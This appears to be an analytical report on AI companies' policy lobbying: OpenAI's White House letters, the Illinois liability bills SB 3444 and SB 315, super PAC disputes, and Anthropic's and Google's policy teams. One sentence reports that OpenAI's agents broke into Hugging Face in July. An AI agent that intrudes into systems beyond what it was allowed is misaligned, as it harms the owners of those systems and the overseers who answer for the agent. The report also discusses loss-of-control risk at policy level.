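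By the next day reporters had found the October letter. Altman replied that it contained ideas for supporting "domestic supply chain/manufacturing", according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*. In a post quoted in a news report carried by LexisNexis, he wrote that rebuilding American industry would help everyone, including OpenAI, but that the tax credit was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI".

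The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, and others saw a contradiction between OpenAI's October letter and Altman's denial. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House on November 18. When FedScoop asked OpenAI about her letter for *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI*, a spokesperson pointed to Altman's post. In January 2026 Warren asked Altman whether the company stood by everything in the October letter.

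### Poor coordination, a real distinction or two messages

It is easier to check whether a company asked for loan guarantees than whether it described a risk fairly. Altman's denial is compatible with the October letter, because he ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's data centres and OpenAI had requested them for manufacturers. In her first letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren went beyond the October letter's text by saying the guarantees could prop up OpenAI's investments in data centres. Cheaper transformers would help those data centres only indirectly.

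His explanation that the letter was about manufacturing was less complete, because OpenAI had also asked for the tax credit to cover data centres. It made that request in a paragraph on "American manufacturing", a loose use of the term, since data centres rent out computing power. Altman was right that a credit differs from a guarantee, but a credit costs taxpayers money every time a company builds, while a guarantee does so only if the borrower fails to pay. At 35 percent, a company building a $10 billion data centre would receive a $3.5 billion credit if all its costs qualified.

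The March filing is harder to reconcile with the denial than October's, although most of the argument was about October's. In March, OpenAI wrote that data centres need a lot of capital, especially when newcomers build them, and backed several ways to provide it. One was "Government offtake and guarantees". Offtake is a promise to buy, so this may have meant guaranteed purchases of computing power. Another was tax credits, loans and other means of "credit enhancement", the financial term for measures, such as loan guarantees, that make lenders more willing to lend.

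OpenAI attributed these ideas to the Trump administration and supported them for the whole industry. Altman could therefore say truthfully that the company had not requested guarantees for its own data centres. Warren wrote that he had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the industry as a whole. She argued that OpenAI would gain a lot from an industry-wide scheme because it had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Friar's "backstop" remark was also closer to what OpenAI had told the White House in March than her retraction suggested.

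Poor coordination probably explains the remark. It embarrassed the company, she withdrew it within hours, and nobody has produced evidence that she was testing the idea on OpenAI's behalf. Altman and the October letter appear to conflict mostly because he oversimplified a real distinction. The case that OpenAI was sending two different messages is weaker. OpenAI had published both White House letters, so anyone could compare them with what Altman said, and he defended the October letter in public once reporters asked about it. His narrow denial does support that case, because it left most readers with the impression that OpenAI wanted no public money while its request for a data centre tax credit still stood.

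A later filing fits Altman's position better. His November post had suggested that the government build and own computing capacity. In May 2026, Lehane (2026) urged congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute" under government control and did not ask for loans or guarantees. Leaving out that request could be a correction, or the filing may address a different subject. OpenAI had already proposed classified government data centres in the October letter.

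Altman answered a damaging remark about money within a day, and took another day to explain a filing that seemed to conflict with his answer. OpenAI can evidently reconcile its statements quickly under pressure. In 2024, it kept opposing SB 1047 after 15 of its employees publicly backed the bill. Investors and the White House would have noticed at once if OpenAI seemed to want a bailout, but very few people notice when a 15-page filing leaves out loss of control. If the gap on severe risk lasts, a lack of pressure is a more likely reason than an inability to keep track of what the company has told governments.

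### What Lehane's signature establishes

By signing all three letters, Lehane took responsibility for them. The signatures also show that his department handled frontier safety rules as well as energy and trade. Kwon signed the SB 1047 letter, but a year later Lehane, by then chief global affairs officer, signed the one related to SB 53. Kwon may have delegated the subject, or Lehane's promotion that year may have made him senior enough to write to a governor.

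His signature is poor evidence of who drafted the letters. The October letter covers grid connection rules, high-voltage equipment, water permits and security standards for defence software, which is more specialised knowledge than one person is likely to have. The letters also describe OpenAI's mission differently. In March it was to ensure that "as AI advances, it benefits everyone". In August OpenAI was "dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", and in October its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Building AI is a different commitment from ensuring that it turns out well, and a single careful author would probably have noticed the change. Several people may have contributed, or perhaps nobody who cared about the mission checked the wording.

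In its October letter, OpenAI asked the government to waive or clarify an export rule for safety work. US law can treat sharing sensitive technical information with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may need a licence before some of its own staff can take part. OpenAI also sought legal immunity for approved tests of whether models produce child abuse material. These requests probably began with safety staff or their lawyers, because the people who run such tests would meet the obstacles first. They lend some support to OpenAI's claim that it takes "technical input" when it forms policy, but they would make testing easier only for companies that choose to do it. In the same section of the letter, OpenAI asked for protection from state safety rules.

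OpenAI doesn't always name a person at the head of a letter. The "From" line of its *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), a letter to Newsom supporting a bill on children and chatbots, reads only "OpenAI".

Lehane's signature also doesn't show whether Altman approved the letters before they went out. Altman defended the October letter on November 7, eleven days after Lehane sent it, so he knew by then what OpenAI had asked for.

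## OpenAI's 2026 reversal on AI liability in Illinois

In February 2026 an Illinois bill, SB 3444, included the two routes to compliance that Chris Lehane had proposed to California: the EU's code and a federal agreement. But in return it offered developers a more valuable benefit, protection from lawsuits over a catastrophe. An OpenAI employee testified for the bill in April, then wrote in May that the company did not support its central provision.

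### What SB 3444 offered developers

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator from Chicago, filed the bill on February 4. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) or more than $100 million of computing power. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the developer of such a model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents.

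One document was a safety and security protocol, which the developer had to follow before releasing the model. It had to summarise how the developer tested its models, which results it would treat as dangerous, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The other was a transparency report, published at release, which summarised the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. Developers could black out trade secrets in both.

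SB 3444 defined a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model had caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. Either someone had created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model had acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 and its March 2025 filing to the White House never mentioned AI escaping human control. SB 3444 covered something close to that, but as one of the harms for which a developer might not be liable.

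SB 3444's liability shield would have protected a company that was careless but not reckless. Suppose its testers overlooked a warning sign that competent testers would have caught, and a terrorist later used the model to make a weapon. Victims could normally sue the company for negligence, but under SB 3444 that claim would fail if the company had met the bill's conditions. The injury threshold also meant, oddly, that a developer would have been better protected after an attack that injured 100 people than after one that injured 99.

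The conditions had generous exceptions. A developer didn't have to publish either document if it could not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially, in capabilities or risk, from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A company with a suitable protocol could also meet the conditions by accepting the EU's requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing, and OpenAI was already well placed to do either.

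### The April testimony and its critics

WIRED reported on April 9 that Caitlin Niedermeyer had testified in favour of SB 3444. PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies her as a member of OpenAI's global affairs team. She argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had used much the same argument to oppose SB 1047. The company could also use it to support SB 3444 because the Illinois law would lapse once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

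OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice told WIRED that the company supported "approaches like this". She said they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology.

Also on April 9, the Senate's AI and social media subcommittee, which Cunningham chaired, held the first of two days of hearings. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, reports that Cunningham wanted to hear testimony on the proposals and find the best way forward. Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented a competing bill, SB 3261.

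Anthropic backed SB 3261 and announced the following week that it opposed SB 3444. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported on April 17 that Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, called SB 3444's liability shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 3261 would have made developers publish a plan for public safety and child protection and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made them liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with its first letter on SB 1047, which proposed shared liability.

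Legal scholars also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter in law when the company does something highly dangerous, so a shield that developers would lose only by acting intentionally or recklessly set the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, so he was likely to object. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, considered SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

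A limited shield has some merit, because a company that faces unlimited claims for its users' crimes may keep useful models off the market. Offering the shield as a reward for publishing safety plans could also encourage companies to publish them. But California's SB 53 already required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, so Illinois would have given up a good deal of legal protection for its residents in return for little new information.

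### Complaints from OpenAI's staff

Transformer reported in June that some OpenAI employees were disappointed that the company had supported the bill. One of them, unnamed in the article, said staff had taken their concerns to the global affairs team. They objected to some of OpenAI's policy actions and to its links with Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helps fund. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

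Transformer dates this meeting only to May, so it may have come after the new testimony in which OpenAI changed its position on the Illinois bill. The super PAC is the only subject the employee is reported to have mentioned, though staff may well have raised liability too, since it was one of their grievances that spring.

### The May testimony and SB 315

By mid-May senators were focusing on another bill. On May 11 Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 315, a bill from the previous year, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Two days later Cunningham presented a package of eight AI bills at a news conference (Schweikert, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026). The package included SB 315, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.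 Cunningham, who sponsored SB 3444, was therefore promoting a package with a much stricter bill in it.

That same week, Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Transformer obtained the testimony, and Miller (2026) relayed the news in *It's just a bill*, published May 15 on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, as did Anthropic.

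| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Optional; publishing one helps a developer qualify for the shield | Compulsory for large developers |
| Outside audits | None; the protocol need only describe "whether and how" the developer uses third parties | Every year, from 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | None | To state authorities, generally within 72 hours |
| Lawsuits | No liability for critical harms if the developer meets the conditions | No new right for individuals to sue under the act |
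| Enforcement | No penalties specified | By the attorney general and the state emergency agency |

OpenAI's largest concession in supporting SB 315 was accepting outside audits. New York's legislators had included audits in their AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, but removed them after the industry objected. Transformer believes that OpenAI had never before endorsed outside audits in a state bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had supported SB 315 from the start, called the two companies' endorsements "a very positive change". But OpenAI accepted little new exposure to lawsuits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, points out that SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue over breaches of the act. The bill also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

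Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and helped align state rules with emerging national standards. She added that OpenAI had been "silent on the provision" about liability, and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

Her account is hard to accept. Cunningham had described SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer, and a company that initiates a bill can't easily claim to have had no view on its main provision, the safe harbor. The bill also contained very little else. Developers did not have to publish a protocol or a report unless they wanted to qualify for the safe harbor.

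OpenAI also had several chances to correct the impression. In comments to WIRED, Radice endorsed the bill's approach without making an exception for liability. A week later, just after Anthropic had attacked the liability shield, OpenAI gave Munis a statement about transparency and its work with California and New York. In the parts she quotes, the company did not disown the shield. A reader commented on Transformer's article that Niedermeyer's sentence about silence was "doing extraordinary work".

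In her defence, the arguments reporters attributed to her in April were about inconsistent state laws and the need for a federal framework, and she may never have spoken about liability. A witness can support a bill despite disliking part of it, though one with serious reservations would normally ask for an amendment. Senators who heard OpenAI support SB 3444 in April had no reason to think the company objected to the one thing the bill would do for developers.

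According to Digital Policy Alert, the Senate passed SB 315 on May 21, both chambers had agreed on it by May 29, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the official record of the earlier bill, shows no committee vote. SB 3444 went back to the committee that assigns legislation on May 22.

### Leading the Future and the question of who speaks for OpenAI

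The employees who confronted Lehane worried that officials might mistake the super PAC's views for the company's. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million, together half of the $50 million they had promised to its wider network. The previous year, Leading the Future and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI was also asking the White House for protection from state rules in 2025, so the two were easy to confuse.

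According to the newsletter Obsolete, Lehane admits advising on the super PAC's launch, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he was in early conversations with Brockman and the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also funds the group. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and was no longer involved.

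Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, as saying that people there see the super PAC Leading the Future as "the real voice of OpenAI". He said congressional offices routinely attribute the super PAC's goals to OpenAI because the company's executives fund it. If he is right, some officials were giving less weight to OpenAI's filings than to a group that, by OpenAI's account, did not represent it. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon had insisted that the super PAC and the global affairs team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

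On June 1 OpenAI tried to settle the matter with a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which Kwon previewed to employees the same day. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It said it did not direct the super PAC or "have visibility into their operations". It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and asked people to judge its views by what it says and does publicly.

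By that standard, OpenAI's public support for SB 3444 in April was its position, whatever it had left unsaid about liability.

OpenAI published the post under "Global Affairs" and gave the author only as "OpenAI". The head of that department had advised the super PAC's founders, which the post didn't mention. The post's denial is technically accurate, because the sentence about directing the group is in the present tense. But an official who relied on the post alone would have thought that OpenAI's only connection to the super PAC was through Brockman.

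Employees were generally pleased with OpenAI's statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy that the company had published it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could "now show congressional staff this blogpost". Jain's remark suggests that researchers wanted an official statement to cite when they talked to Congress themselves, and that they had nothing as clear before June.

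Transformer then reported text messages that contradicted the company's account. On May 3 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with the two men who run Leading the Future. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither the super PAC nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that the two men made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given money to Build American AI or been involved with it.

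Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, which is the confusion employees were complaining about. Outsiders can't fully check this because Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors. In February, Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to regard them as purely personal.

The dispute among staff continued after the June post. By mid-July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that backs candidates who favour stricter rules for frontier AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and Wolfe gave $5,000. The sums are tiny compared with Brockman's, but the donors included people whose job is to study AI's risks.

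In September Brockman told colleagues that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time" to the super PAC Leading the Future. In an internal message, he wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". The New York Times obtained the message, and Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quoted it. The decision cost the super PAC a second $25 million that the couple had pledged, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

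On October 2 Semafor published Lovely's report on leaked OpenAI Slack messages, under a headline crediting employees with forcing the company's president to back down. Brockman's own words partly support that, since he gave the effect on colleagues as a reason, but he also mentioned the company's reputation. Politicians were claiming credit too. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced that "the pressure is working". Employees had also grown angrier since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

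Lovely argues in his newsletter, Obsolete, that OpenAI's leaders want to defeat regulation and have put "layers between the company and dirty tricks" so that their own staff won't feel responsible. If he is right, this is two-track messaging with employees as one of the audiences. He infers the motive from the pattern of denials and from Lehane's work for the crypto industry, and cites no document in which anyone states it.

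### Why OpenAI changed its position on liability

Brockman wrote that colleagues' reactions had influenced him, but nobody has produced a comparable statement about the Illinois reversal. OpenAI dropped the bill after employees complained, but the timing does not prove that staff pressure was the cause, because several other things happened in the same five weeks. Open dissent among employees had not changed the company's position on SB 1047, so it would be surprising if quieter complaints alone had been enough in 2026.

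SB 3444's poor prospects are better documented. By mid-April, experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. Its own sponsor chaired the AI subcommittee, where the bill had been since February, yet the Senate extended the deadline for committee action three times without a vote. After Cunningham announced the new package on May 13, OpenAI gave up very little by disowning the shield.

That explains why OpenAI had little to lose from the disavowal, but not why it went on to support compulsory audits. It could have let SB 3444 fail and said nothing about SB 315. Bad publicity doesn't explain that support either. Legal immunity for mass deaths is easy to attack in a headline, so the company had good reason to distance itself from the idea, but it could have done so without endorsing a stricter bill.

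Anthropic's position helps explain the second step. Transformer traces SB 315 to SB 3261, which Anthropic already supported. If OpenAI had stayed out, legislators would have heard one leading AI company accept audits while its main competitor did not. Audits that apply to both companies also put neither at a disadvantage to the other, so they are easier to accept than a promise that binds only one.

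OpenAI may have been changing its strategy anyway. During the week of the May testimony, it supported an international body to govern AI and called for CAISI, the federal testing centre, to develop auditing standards. SB 315 also suited Lehane's "reverse federalism", because it closely follows the laws of California and New York. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois lawmakers, at the urging of industry lobbyists, were also trying to create a "de facto" national standard. SB 3444 suited this plan poorly because its main feature was a liability shield. But if OpenAI had settled on the strategy before April, its support for SB 3444 is hard to explain.

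A spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, said OpenAI might have come to appreciate the stakes, or Lehane might simply be "reading the room".

Several of these causes probably contributed to the reversal. SB 3444 was failing, while SB 315 fitted OpenAI's multistate plan and was already accepted by its competitor. Staff complaints and bad press may have affected the wording of the endorsement more than the decision to back the bill. OpenAI could have endorsed SB 315 without mentioning the shield, but Niedermeyer explicitly rejected it, which was what critics inside and outside the company most wanted. A dated internal message about SB 315 would test this explanation by showing whether OpenAI decided to back the bill before or after employees met Lehane.

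### Who approved the April testimony

Neither Transformer nor Munis reports who approved Niedermeyer's April testimony or whether any safety staff saw it. She worked in Lehane's department, and a company spokesperson endorsed the same bill, so she was evidently not acting on her own. Lehane also ran communications at the time, so poor coordination between departments can't explain why neither the testimony nor the press statement mentioned a reservation about liability. His position doesn't prove that he read either text.

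Lack of time is not a good excuse, because Cunningham filed the bill two months before OpenAI testified. If the bill began as OpenAI's initiative, somebody at the company knew what it contained even earlier. The two alternative ways to qualify for the liability shield match those in Lehane's letter to California, which suggests that the idea came from global affairs and not from a research team.

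Safety staff could have helped with the passages on testing, danger thresholds and the protection of unreleased models, but policy staff could equally have copied those subjects from frameworks that AI companies had already published. The employees' disappointment shows that some people at OpenAI disagreed with the testimony, but not whether safety researchers saw it beforehand. A researcher who had objected to a draft and been overruled would be just as disappointed as one who first learned of the testimony from WIRED.

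## Anthropic and Google: two other ways of dividing the work

Chris Lehane, a political veteran, runs the OpenAI department that signed the company's main filings of 2025. Anthropic and Google organise the work differently. A co-founder of Anthropic led its policy team until March 2026, and its chief executive writes a good deal about policy himself. Google responds to governments through the parent company's global affairs office, although its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its own policy staff.

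If the gap between public statements and filings exists mainly because policy staff and technical leaders work apart, Anthropic should have a small gap and Google a large one. The three companies answered the White House's request for views on its AI Action Plan within a week of each other in March 2025, so changes in the political climate can't explain the differences between their responses.

### Who has led policy at Anthropic

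Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was its head of public policy for more than five years before giving up the job in March 2026, according to The Verge. His background was in journalism and policy, not research. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, describes him as a technical journalist who covered supercomputers and neural networks before he became OpenAI's policy director. He also writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter with more than 100,000 readers. With this background, he understands why researchers worry about losing control of AI without needing a colleague to explain it.

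Under Clark, Anthropic recruited from government much as OpenAI did. Varnham O'Regan, a reporter for The Information, wrote that Anthropic had hired several former Biden staffers early in the year, probably 2025, and that this had annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration. In June the company was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican, but after more discussion it dropped the candidate and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* reports that the company also pays lobbying firms from both parties and put a policy official from Trump's first term on its board.

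In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Clark would become head of public benefit and run the new Anthropic Institute, which has three research teams. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what the company's models can do. The others study how people use AI and what it does to the economy. Heck took over as head of public policy. She had led policy on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the White House National Security Council, and then worked for the payments company Stripe.

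Heck had run the team for less than five months when Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August. Cuéllar had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, and had worked in three presidential administrations, according to Anthropic's announcement. Since January he had also been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public benefit mission, but he left the trust to take the job.

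Cuéllar's title and White House experience resemble Lehane's, but he already knew the subject. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, he co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, California's AI safety law. He reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Cuéllar leads all the company's policy work, so Heck presumably now reports to him. Anthropic's announcements don't specify whom Clark reported to as head of policy, though as a founder he surely had ready access to the chief executive.

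### An unsigned response from Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) sent its response to the White House on March 6. The response is unsigned and lists no author or contact, only the company's address and telephone number. The only person from Anthropic it names is the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Clark's team probably wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the public policy unit is responsible for drafting the proposals Anthropic shares with lawmakers. That report came a year later, but no other team is an obvious candidate. Drafting at Anthropic therefore seems to work as it does at OpenAI, and the two companies differed mainly in who led the drafters.

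Amodei's influence on the response is easy to see. Anthropic used his phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to explain what it meant by powerful AI. It told the White House that such systems could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027, citing "current research trajectories". It referred officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, for a fuller discussion. OpenAI also cited an optimistic essay by its chief executive.

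Anthropic's public announcement was slightly bolder than its filing. In the announcement, the company expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", while in the filing it wrote only that this "could" happen. OpenAI had done the opposite, using "AGI" with officials and a vaguer phrase with the public. Both changes are small, and an editor could have made either one without much thought.

Anthropic told the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm. Few companies tell a government that their own product is becoming more dangerous, and OpenAI's response contained nothing comparable.

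The passage on compulsory testing is more cautious than it looks when quoted. Anthropic made the duty depend on evidence of critical risks, and said the government must first be able to gather and weigh that evidence. So it was asking for federal testing capacity in 2025 and a legal duty at some later date. Even that was at odds with the politics of the time. Meyer (2025) reports in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Anthropic wanted the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration's mass firings had hit hard.

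Other requests would have helped Anthropic's business. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and a search for every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, so that agencies could add AI to those tasks. Anthropic sells AI systems, so it had an obvious interest in the last request.

### Where Anthropic's filing is quieter than Amodei

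Loss of control comes up once in the ten pages. In a list of security measures, Anthropic suggested that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what might be needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act largely on their own. It did not explain why anyone might lose control of them, and the surrounding proposals are about espionage and theft.

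Amodei had been much plainer a few weeks earlier, in remarks that Business Insider reported in February 2025. He said Anthropic was mostly worried about misuse and AI autonomy, which he described as possible "threats to the lives of millions of people". The quotation comes from the Future of Life Institute, Mark Brakel's employer, which tracks AI companies' lobbying and their leaders' statements about extreme risks. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its selection isn't neutral, but the remark is recent enough to compare fairly with Anthropic's filing, which covered misuse in detail and barely mentioned autonomy.

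A bot reposted Anthropic's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter wished the company had admitted that bad things could happen "by accident", and that avoiding them might mean changing what companies build as well as testing it afterwards.

Anthropic had room for the omitted material, because the White House allowed 15 pages and the company used ten. The company also knew about it, since Clark, a founder who followed AI research closely, was in charge of policy, and the drafters had chief executive Amodei's writing in front of them. There is no evidence that Clark or Amodei approved the final wording, but it would be strange if neither knew roughly what the company was telling a new administration.

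More probably, Anthropic chose the arguments it thought this White House would accept. The administration had asked how to sustain American "dominance", and Anthropic used the same word in its first sentence and its conclusion. Biological weapons and Chinese models fit that frame, but an AI system that disobeys its American developer does not. Anthropic may also have thought that officials could do more about weapons, on which they have classified knowledge, than about loss of control, which developers would have to prevent. But that wouldn't explain why it didn't ask the government to fund research on loss of control.

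This partly resembles two-track messaging, since people who knew about a danger gave one audience a weaker account of it. The motive is less clear than in a letter opposing a safety bill. Anthropic used the frame to argue for government testing of its own models, including compulsory testing if the evidence called for it, and a company that only wanted officials to leave it alone would not do that. Still, an official who read only the filing would have concluded that the danger from AI depends almost entirely on who gets hold of it.

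### Policy texts under Amodei's own name

In its March response, Anthropic did not request preemption of state AI laws, which both OpenAI and Google wanted. Three months later, Amodei himself argued against a federal moratorium on state AI laws in an article published by The New York Times on June 5, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, he wanted states to keep their power to set transparency and safety standards, and warned that preemption could weaken oversight. At the time, Anthropic was lobbying against the provision in President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" that would have overridden those laws.

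Amodei and the company's lobbyists were making the same case in the same weeks. He had also signed Anthropic's second letter on SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2026 he published an essay on slowing the pace of AI development. A chief executive who argues in public about a particular bill has plainly read about it and can't later blame the policy team for the company's position. This applies to Amodei even though his newspaper article wasn't a policy filing and somebody may have helped him write it.

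Anthropic continued to ask for some of the measures it hadn't secured. Commenting on the final AI Action Plan, it welcomed the support for infrastructure and safety testing and said that many of the recommendations reflected its own response. It also called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development "crucial next steps". In March it had only urged the government to encourage companies to share more information. Anthropic had since taken a firmer position in public, and it presented that position to the administration as well.

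In October 2025, while he was still head of policy, Clark also warned the public about unpredictable AI systems in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". The essay prompted David Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering. Anthropic's head of policy thus sometimes wrote public warnings himself in 2025, whereas at OpenAI it is at least conceivable that the head of policy and the person writing such a warning never discussed it.

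Because a founder ran policy at Anthropic, the company is a useful check on the divided-authority explanation. Its filing matched its leaders' statements more closely than OpenAI's matched its own leaders', and Anthropic's later lobbying was closer still. When Illinois legislators considered a liability shield in 2026, Anthropic opposed it, which was again consistent with its earlier letters. But the filing still differed from what Anthropic's leaders said about loss of control. Putting a founder in charge of policy may help with some subjects, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will raise the most alarming one with the government.

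Speaking up has also become riskier for Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted its technology after a dispute over military uses, and the administration temporarily barred it from selling its two best models to foreigners. Business Standard reports that Cuéllar's task includes finding common ground with that administration. Anthropic therefore has good reason to send Washington softer filings, whoever signs them, though it's unclear whether it will.

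### Google's global affairs office and DeepMind's policy staff

Kent Walker, president of global affairs for Google and its parent, Alphabet, joined in 2006 and oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world, according to his Google staff profile, *Kent Walker*. His department handles antitrust cases, privacy, copyright and trade as well as AI. In June 2024 he set out the company's views on AI law himself, publishing seven principles for regulation and endorsing five bills in Congress.

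DeepMind has a policy team too. Its head, Owen Larter, leads work on regulation in the United States, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter*. His team also helps governments adopt AI more quickly, so it promotes the technology to the same officials it advises on rules.

Tom Lue, a lawyer, oversees DeepMind's policy team. Stanford University's *Tom Lue* lists him as vice president of frontier AI global affairs at DeepMind, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. He was previously DeepMind's general counsel, and before that a lawyer at the White House budget office. Because he oversees both policy and safety governance staff, the policy team probably knows what the laboratory considers dangerous. If information gets lost, it is more likely to happen between DeepMind and Google, its parent company.

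Even there, ignorance seems unlikely, because people have moved between the two teams. Nicklas Lundblad, who led DeepMind's policy work in 2023, had spent 13 years at Google, including more than five running its government affairs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (OECD, *Nicklas Lundblad*). Jennifer Bernal, an acting head of policy at DeepMind, had managed Google's policy on media and intellectual property in the same region (*Jennifer Bernal*, OECD AI observatory profile). They would have known how the parent company approaches a consultation and probably whom to call about it.

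Google has not disclosed who settles disagreements between the teams. Lue and Walker both have "global affairs" in their titles, which may mean that Lue reports to Walker, to DeepMind's chief executive or to both. Lue's biography doesn't include his reporting line.

DeepMind's policy staff also seem to work on what its executives say. In May 2026 the laboratory advertised for an "executive policy engagement manager" in London. Candidates needed experience of drafting speeches, briefings or policy positions for top executives or senior officials, according to Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Manager, DeepMind* (2026). If the person hired does this work at DeepMind, the same small group will help write both the laboratory's public statements and its policy positions, and any gap between them would be hard to attribute to poor communication.

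### Google's response to the White House

In March 2025 the company filed its response under Google's name. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) opens with a docket number and a date, and has no covering letter from an executive. Walker presented it to the public, according to Investing.com's *Google suggests policy reforms to secure U.S. as AI powerhouse* (2025), and Google's announcement doesn't mention DeepMind.

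The executive summary mentions DeepMind only in a footnote, as the employer of scientists who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, including Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive. Google cited the prize as evidence of AI's benefits. Two pages later, it complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored the harm misguided regulation does.

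| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and length | March 13, 15 pages | March 6, 10 pages | March 13, 12 pages |
| State AI laws | Protection from some of them for companies that join a voluntary partnership | No request | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models |
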